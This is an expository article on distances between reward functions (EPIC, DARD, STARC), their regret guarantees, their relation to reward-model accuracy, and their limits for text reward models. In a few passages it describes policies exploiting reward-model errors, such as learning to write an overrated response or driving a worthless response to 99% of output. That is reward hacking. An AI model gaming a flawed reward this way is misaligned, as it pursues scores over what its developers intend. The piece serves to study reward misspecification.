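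One way to test a distance between reward functions is to use it to identify which of several agents a reward function came from, by finding the most similar reward functions whose agents are known. In the game StarCraft II, with game scores as rewards, SRRD identified the right agent 76.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for DARD, 67.4% for EPIC and 65.5% for plain correlation. The differences were much smaller when the rewards were inferred from the agents' behavior.

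### STARC and two-sided guarantees

In a known environment, a reward function can change in one more way without changing how it ranks policies. Suppose an attempt to enter the kitchen succeeds 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for every attempt is equivalent to a reward of 1.25 for each success and 0 for each failure, because the policy controls only whether to try. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution. It includes any change to the rewards of impossible transitions. Two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

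STARC (Standardized Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that ignore exactly these differences. The calculation has three steps:

1. Canonicalize both rewards, removing potential shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Normalize each result by dividing it by a measure of its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the two normalized rewards.

The most practical canonicalization fixes any policy $\pi$, such as one that acts at random, and estimates its expected return $V^\pi(s)$ from each state. It then replaces each reward with

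$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S') - V^\pi(s)\big]$$

where $S'$ is drawn from the environment's real transitions. The result measures how much better it is to take action $a$ once and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. In the robot example with a random policy, it gives the same 0.5 and −0.5 as EPIC.

A policy's average return is the sum, over all transitions, of each transition's reward times its discounted frequency under that policy. Changing a reward function in certain directions doesn't affect how any two policies compare. Canonicalization removes those directions and normalization removes length, which leaves only the angle between two reward functions. The worst-case regret grows with that angle.

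Skalse and colleagues define two properties that a distance $d$ should have. It is sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever reward 2 rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

A small distance then guarantees that switching to a policy that reward 2 prefers can't lose much of the return available under reward 1. The distance is complete if there is also a constant $L > 0$ such that at least one such switch loses at least $L$ times $d$ times the range of returns available under reward 1. A large distance then guarantees that optimizing reward 2 can lose a lot of return under reward 1.

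Every STARC distance is provably both sound and complete in environments with finitely many states and actions. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. Those constants can matter in practice. Regret cannot exceed the full range, so the upper bound on regret is informative only when $d$ is below $1/U$.

EPIC is neither sound nor complete by these definitions. This doesn't contradict Gleave and colleagues' bound, which Skalse and colleagues extend from best policies to any pair of policies. The bound limits the loss only in proportion to the overall size of the rewards, $\|R_1\|_2$, which can be very large even when all policies have nearly the same return. Suppose two reward functions share large, varied values of around 1,000 on impossible transitions but have opposite values of 1 and −1 on the possible ones. If the coverage distribution includes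 impossible transitions, as Skalse and colleagues assume, the EPIC distance is close to zero even though the best policy under one reward is the worst under the other.

EPIC can also give a positive distance between rewards that rank policies identically in a given environment. Suppose a button in the hall sends the robot to the kitchen or the cellar at random. One reward gives 1 for the kitchen and 0.1 for the cellar, the other swaps these values, and both give 0 for everything else. Both favor pressing the button as early and as often as possible, whatever the odds, but their EPIC distance is above zero. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that S′-redistribution alone can bring the EPIC distance between two rewards arbitrarily close to 1, even though they rank policies identically in the environment. DARD isn't complete either,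 because its last term can include impossible transitions.

These objections matter most if the environment is known and won't change. An evaluator who expects it to change may want a distance that includes differences on currently impossible transitions, as EPIC does.

### How closely the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For 49,152 pairs of reward functions, they computed each measure and the regret from following the best policy for the wrong reward.

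| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, same normalization and distance as EPIC | 0.856 |
| STARC, using sums of absolute values | 0.873 |

The STARC canonicalization beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 matched comparisons, so its advantage doesn't depend on one particular combination of size and distance measures. The choice of measures also matters, because EPIC's canonicalization had a correlation of only 0.052 when different ones were used.

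In environments this small, a computer can calculate everything exactly. Reacher has continuous states, so Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distances from samples. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct value is 0. The other estimates were 1.26 for a similar reward, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the exact opposite. The order is right, but on this scale unrelated rewards should be about 1.41 apart and opposites 2. The estimates for the shaped copy and the opposite are both closer to 1.41 than they should be, as would happen if noise dominated the estimates.

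Researchers also disagree about how much computation STARC requires. Skalse and colleagues say it requires little, since the evaluator only has to estimate the returns of one fixed policy. Nyanhongo and colleagues reply that this estimate can take about as much computation as training a policy, which reward distances are supposed to avoid.

### Distance to a known reward

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used EPIC to evaluate learned rewards in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, one of the few studies to do so. They learned rewards from simulated preferences while training a policy, then froze each reward and trained a new policy on it. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, training the first policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse. This is probably because the preference data came to consist mostly of good runs, with little about how to get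 from bad behavior to good.

The study reports EPIC distances for a simpler task, a 10-by-10 grid. The distance to the true reward began to rise after 400,000 training steps, but the new policies did not get noticeably worse. This is consistent with EPIC's guarantee, because a larger distance allows more regret but doesn't require it. The study doesn't report EPIC distances for HalfCheetah, so it doesn't show whether they would have predicted the failures there.

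Some recent work uses a simpler measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares how two reward functions rank a set of runs and ranges from −1 to 1. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a value of 0.72 for its method on a simulated walking task, compared with 0.26 to 0.65 for four other methods. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient because training policies would take too many resources, and lists its coverage of all runs, instead of only the highest-ranked ones, as an advantage. That breadth can be a drawback for predicting the result of training, because optimization depends most on the top of the ranking.

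The PointMaze experiment, the comparison of 223 measures and the study by McKinney and colleagues all measured distance to a reward the researchers already knew. Yu and colleagues recommend distance metrics for datasets that contain true rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways to manage without one. The first is to learn a stand-in from a large human dataset and measure distances to that. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, a candidate 0.10 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true reward. But confirming the 0.05 would require knowing the true reward. The second is to group learned rewards by their distances to one another and put more trust in larger groups. That works only if the rewards in a group do not share the same mistake.

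## Why formal distances are rarely computed for text

Formal distances become much simpler for a chatbot that writes one reply. The prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the episode then ends. Every response leads to the same end state, whose potential is 0 by convention, so potential shaping reduces to

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \Phi(x)$$

This is the same arbitrary function of the prompt that preference data cannot determine.

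Canonicalizing a reward model means subtracting each prompt's average score:

$$c(r)(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y')\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of responses that the evaluator chooses. The remaining terms in EPIC and DARD are either zero or the same for every response, so they don't affect the correlation. S′-redistribution has no effect because there is only one possible next state.

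This leaves a within-prompt correlation $\rho$ between the two models' centered scores, which corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a STARC distance equal to half the straight-line distance between two rewards of length 1. This is $\tfrac12\sqrt{2-2\rho}$, which is the same number. For single replies, the choice between EPIC and STARC hardly matters if both give the responses the same weights.

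### A worked comparison

Suppose two reward models score three responses to each of two prompts.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | A, centered | B, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 7 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Second | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 1, 0 |

The correlation between the models' six raw scores is misleading. It is −0.68, close to that of opposites, and is negative only because A gives higher scores on the second prompt and B on the first. That difference is irrelevant because a policy has no control over its prompts. Once the scores are centered within each prompt, their products add up to 3 and each model's squares add up to 4, so the correlation is 3/4 = 0.75 and the distance is 0.35. The models rank five of the six pairs of responses the same way and differ only on the second and third responses to the second prompt.

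The distance ignores a change of scale only if the change applies to the whole reward model. If B's scores on the second prompt were 10, 30 and 20, the models would still agree on five of six pairs, but the correlation would fall to 0.42 and the distance would rise to 0.54. The difference in scale matters when improving on one prompt makes a policy worse on another, because B now gives the second prompt far more weight. It doesn't matter for best-of-N, which handles each prompt separately, and GRPO's usual rescaling removes it. The average of the two prompts' separate correlations also wouldn't show the change, since it would stay at 0.75.

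### How distance relates to accuracy

Accuracy and distance both depend on the gap between two responses' scores. For two responses drawn independently for the same prompt, let $g_A$ be the gap under one reward function and $g_B$ the gap under the other. Accuracy is the share of response pairs for which $g_A$ and $g_B$ have the same sign. The distance depends on the within-prompt correlation, which equals the correlation between $g_A$ and $g_B$, so it reflects the sizes of the gaps as well as their signs.

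If the scores are jointly Gaussian, with the same spread on every prompt, the sizes add no information. After rescaling, the gaps can be written as

$$g_A = U, \qquad g_B = \rho\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;V$$

where $U$ and $V$ are independent standard normal variables. The point $(U,V)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The first gap is positive on one side of a line through the origin, and the second is positive on one side of another line, at an angle $\theta = \arccos\rho$ to the first. The signs differ only in the two wedges between the lines, which cover a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of the circle. Therefore

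$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

Writing $a$ for accuracy, the distance is

$$D = \sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}(1-a)\Big)$$

| Accuracy | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 99% | 0.9995 | 0.016 |

For an accurate reward model, the distance is about 1.57 times the error rate. An evaluator who knows the accuracy can calculate the distance from it, and both measures rank reward models in the same order. The noise model that Wen and colleagues used is a special case, in which a fraction $\rho^2$ of a gain is real.

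### When a distance adds information

A distance can reveal rare but very large errors that barely affect accuracy. Suppose true rewards have a standard normal distribution, and a reward model reproduces them exactly for 999 responses in 1,000 but gives the remaining response, whose quality is random, a score of 30. Its accuracy is 99.9%, but its correlation with the true reward is only 0.73 and its distance is 0.37, about the same as for a Gaussian model with 75% accuracy. A policy trained on this reward model could learn to write the overrated response.

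But the evaluator first has to find such a response, and a sample of 200 responses has only an 18% chance of containing one. The estimated distance is about 0.54 if the sample contains one and 0 if it doesn't, so repeated tests of the same reward model could give very different results.

Nonlinear changes to the scores also affect distance without affecting accuracy. In the earlier example with clear, vague, confused and gibberish responses, two reward models ranked all four correctly, but one squeezed the scores of the likely responses into a narrow range. The distance between the models is 0.24 if the evaluator weights the four responses equally, but only 0.06 if it weights them by how often the policy writes them. Yet without a KL penalty, training on the squeezed scores takes about 25 times as long. Normalization removes the difference in scale that slows training, so a distance can't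 replace a measurement of reward variance.

Wen and colleagues came closest to testing whether a distance predicts more than accuracy does. They correlated the gold model's scores with another reward model's scores on five responses to each prompt, then averaged the correlations over prompts. They also computed accuracy and Kendall's tau on five responses per prompt. The table shows how well each measure predicted the share of the possible gain that a policy kept.

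| Measure | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Accuracy | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |

Without ties, Kendall's tau is a rescaled accuracy, so the two should predict equally well. The within-prompt correlation's lead over accuracy is no larger than tau's, so it is probably noise too. But these reward models differed only in how many training labels the researchers had flipped at random. Random flips probably produce errors close to the Gaussian case, where a distance shouldn't help. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on reward models with rare, large errors.

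### What stands in the way

The most basic obstacle is that there is no true reward to measure from, and a stand-in helps only if it is very accurate. Suppose a stand-in orders 75% of pairs correctly and a candidate agrees with it on 90%. If the scores are Gaussian, the stand-in is 0.38 from the true reward and the candidate is 0.16 from the stand-in, so the candidate is between 0.23 and 0.54 from the true reward, or roughly 64% to 86% accurate. Counting disagreements gives a slightly narrower range, 65% to 85%, without assuming anything about the scores.

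A distance also requires true rewards on a common scale, but people usually supply only comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an evaluator can estimate the gap in reward between two responses from the share of people who prefer one of them. If 73% prefer it, the estimated gap is 1, but the margin of error is about 1.4 with ten votes and still 0.44 with 100. If the vote is unanimous, the estimated gap is infinite. Judge models that only name the better response produce no scores to correlate.

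Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem, because the true reward can be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. If half the responses to a prompt are correct and score one standard deviation higher on average than the incorrect ones, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5. But the same labels give a best-of-N curve, which shows directly how often the reward model selects a correct answer.

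The result also depends on which responses the evaluator includes. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared reward models and judges with human ratings of answers to open-ended questions. Correlations fell substantially when the answers were of similar quality or when annotators disagreed about them. Some of this drop is restriction of range. If the spread of true quality halves while the errors stay the same, the same reward model's correlation falls from 0.75 to 0.49 and its distance rises from 0.35 to 0.50. A distance reported without a description of the responses is therefore nearly meaningless.

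No sample covers everything that a trained policy might write. Gleave and colleagues point out that any black-box test of a reward model, including training a policy on it, can predict behavior only in situations that come up during the test. Training still has an advantage because it keeps moving the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates, which a fixed sample contains only by chance.

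Treating each token as a separate step makes the problem worse. The state is then the text so far, and adding a given token leads to only one next state. EPIC, however, draws states independently. A sample of 1,000 responses with 200 tokens each contains about 200,000 partial texts, so a randomly drawn text continues another by one token only about once in 200,000 draws. Nearly all the other draws are impossible transitions, such as from half a recipe to the middle of a contract, and a reward model's scores for them would be meaningless.

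STARC uses only real transitions, but it requires the expected final score from every partial text. Estimating this from 16 continuations per partial text would take 3.2 million continuations in total. The extra work doesn't change how whole responses compare because, without discounting, the canonicalized rewards for a response's tokens add up to its score minus the prompt's average, which is the centered score described earlier.

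The worst-case guarantees are too loose for choosing between reward models. EPIC's bound on regret grows with $K$, the largest ratio between a response's probability under a policy and its probability in the test. In the earlier example with a KL penalty, training raised a worthless response from one in a million to 99% of the policy's output, so $K$ is about a million if the test uses responses from the starting policy. With rewards of about size 1 and a single step, the bound on regret is then about 3.2 million at a distance of 0.2 and 4.8 million at 0.3. Guaranteeing regret below 1 would require a distance under $6 \times 10^{-8}$, which for Gaussian scores means an accuracy above 99.999996%.

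Finally, practitioners can usually test the policy itself. Computing a distance avoids training a policy, but for text, reliable labels are often scarcer than compute, and a distance to the true reward needs them too. An evaluator who has labeled a pool of responses can run best-of-N on it with almost no extra work. A short training run takes more work, but it produces responses that people can read and judge.

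### Attempts on images and text

The closest published example is *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023), which used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description, as the reward model. The researchers trained a simulated humanoid robot to hold poses such as kneeling. At each step, the robot earned a higher reward the more closely its image matched the phrase "a humanoid robot kneeling".

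For this task, people labeled images as showing the goal or not, which gave the researchers a true reward of 1 or 0. The reward depended only on the state the robot reached, so canonicalization subtracted a single constant, and EPIC reduced to an ordinary correlation. This shortcut works because there is only one task. If an evaluator applied it to a set of prompts, treating each finished text as a state, each prompt's arbitrary constant would remain. In the worked comparison, the result would be a misleading distance of 0.92 instead of 0.35.

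Rocamonde and colleagues tested four sizes of CLIP as reward models for training a robot to kneel. The EPIC distance to the human labels fell smoothly as the model grew, but the robot's success rate was 0% with the three smaller models and 100% with the largest. The distance correctly ranked the largest model first, but it couldn't be used to predict how large the model had to be for training to work. They also found that removing irrelevant image information reduced the distance. They couldn't tell whether this improved the robot's kneeling, because the largest model had already reached 100% without it.

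Searches of arXiv found no paper that computes EPIC, DARD or STARC for a reward model over text. Blog posts and companies' internal work may contain examples.

One study had most of what is needed to compute a formal distance. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used a known reward model to train small Pythia models to avoid toxic language, then tried to recover that reward model from the trained policies' outputs. Their main comparisons used accuracy, F1 and Kendall's tau. For the smaller policy, they saved a recovered reward model after each of 60 training epochs. Eight of these had similarly high F1 scores but differed widely in the rewards they gave to toxic and non-toxic sentences. Joselowitz and colleagues interpret the eight as different plausible accounts of the policy's goal. Formal distances between them could show how much of the variation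 was only a shift or a change of scale.

### Comparing reward models with each other

Most of these obstacles concern the true reward and do not apply when an evaluator only wants to know how similar two reward models are. Both models can score as many responses as needed, without labels. The evaluator samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts each model's average score for the prompt from its individual scores, and computes the correlation between the two models' adjusted scores.

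Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, made a similar comparison using only the order of the scores. They had ten open reward models score every possible one-token response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", about 128,000 responses for the Llama models and 256,000 for the Gemma models. This covers every possible response, which is impossible for longer texts, but no sensible policy would write most of these tokens.

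Average scores on the shared tokens ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, and variances from less than 0.001 to 12.0, so raw differences between scores would have been useless. Kendall's tau was positive for every pair of models, but the rankings varied considerably. Of two models from the same developer, one gave its lowest scores mainly to violent words and slurs, and the other mainly to fragments of code. Reward models with the same base model, the same developer or a similar size tended to be more alike. Similarity in base model and RewardBench rank together explained 80% of the variation in how closely the models agreed. Whether the same similarities hold for full answers is less certain.

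*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) instead compares how reward models rank full responses. It builds reward models from written criteria and compares their rankings with those of five open reward models, on prompts about sycophancy, discrimination, politics, and helpfulness and harmfulness. For two of the three language models in the study, Gemma and Qwen, the new reward model agreed with the open ones about as closely as they agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for GPT-OSS. The paper warns that closer agreement isn't necessarily desirable.

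A distance is better suited to finding near-duplicates. If the distance between two reward models on a leaderboard is almost zero on varied responses, their high scores are not independent evidence that a method works, and combining them in an ensemble will add little. Judging whether a distance is almost zero requires a reference point, such as the distance between two reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Two models from different developers that are much closer than that may have a common origin.

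A distance can also track changes between versions of a reward model. The first version of Skywork's 27B Gemma model gave one-token responses an average score of −30.4 with a variance of 12.0. The second version's average was −9.3 and its variance 1.0. Any filter with a fixed score threshold would have needed a new one, but the averages and variances don't show whether the model's preferences had changed. Centering and rescaling the scores removes differences in average and variance and leaves the changes in how the model compares responses.

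McKinney and colleagues could track the distance to a known reward in their grid world. For text, a developer can instead compare each new version of the reward model with the previous one, both on a fixed set of responses and on new responses from the current policy. If the distance is 0.1 on the fixed set but 0.4 on the new responses, some of the increase may be because the new responses are more alike. The developer should therefore also use the new responses to measure the distance between two copies of the same version trained with different seeds. If that distance is much smaller than 0.4, the two versions do differ in how they score what the policy now writes. The distance can't show which version is right, so human annotators should start with the pairs of responses that the two versions rank differently.
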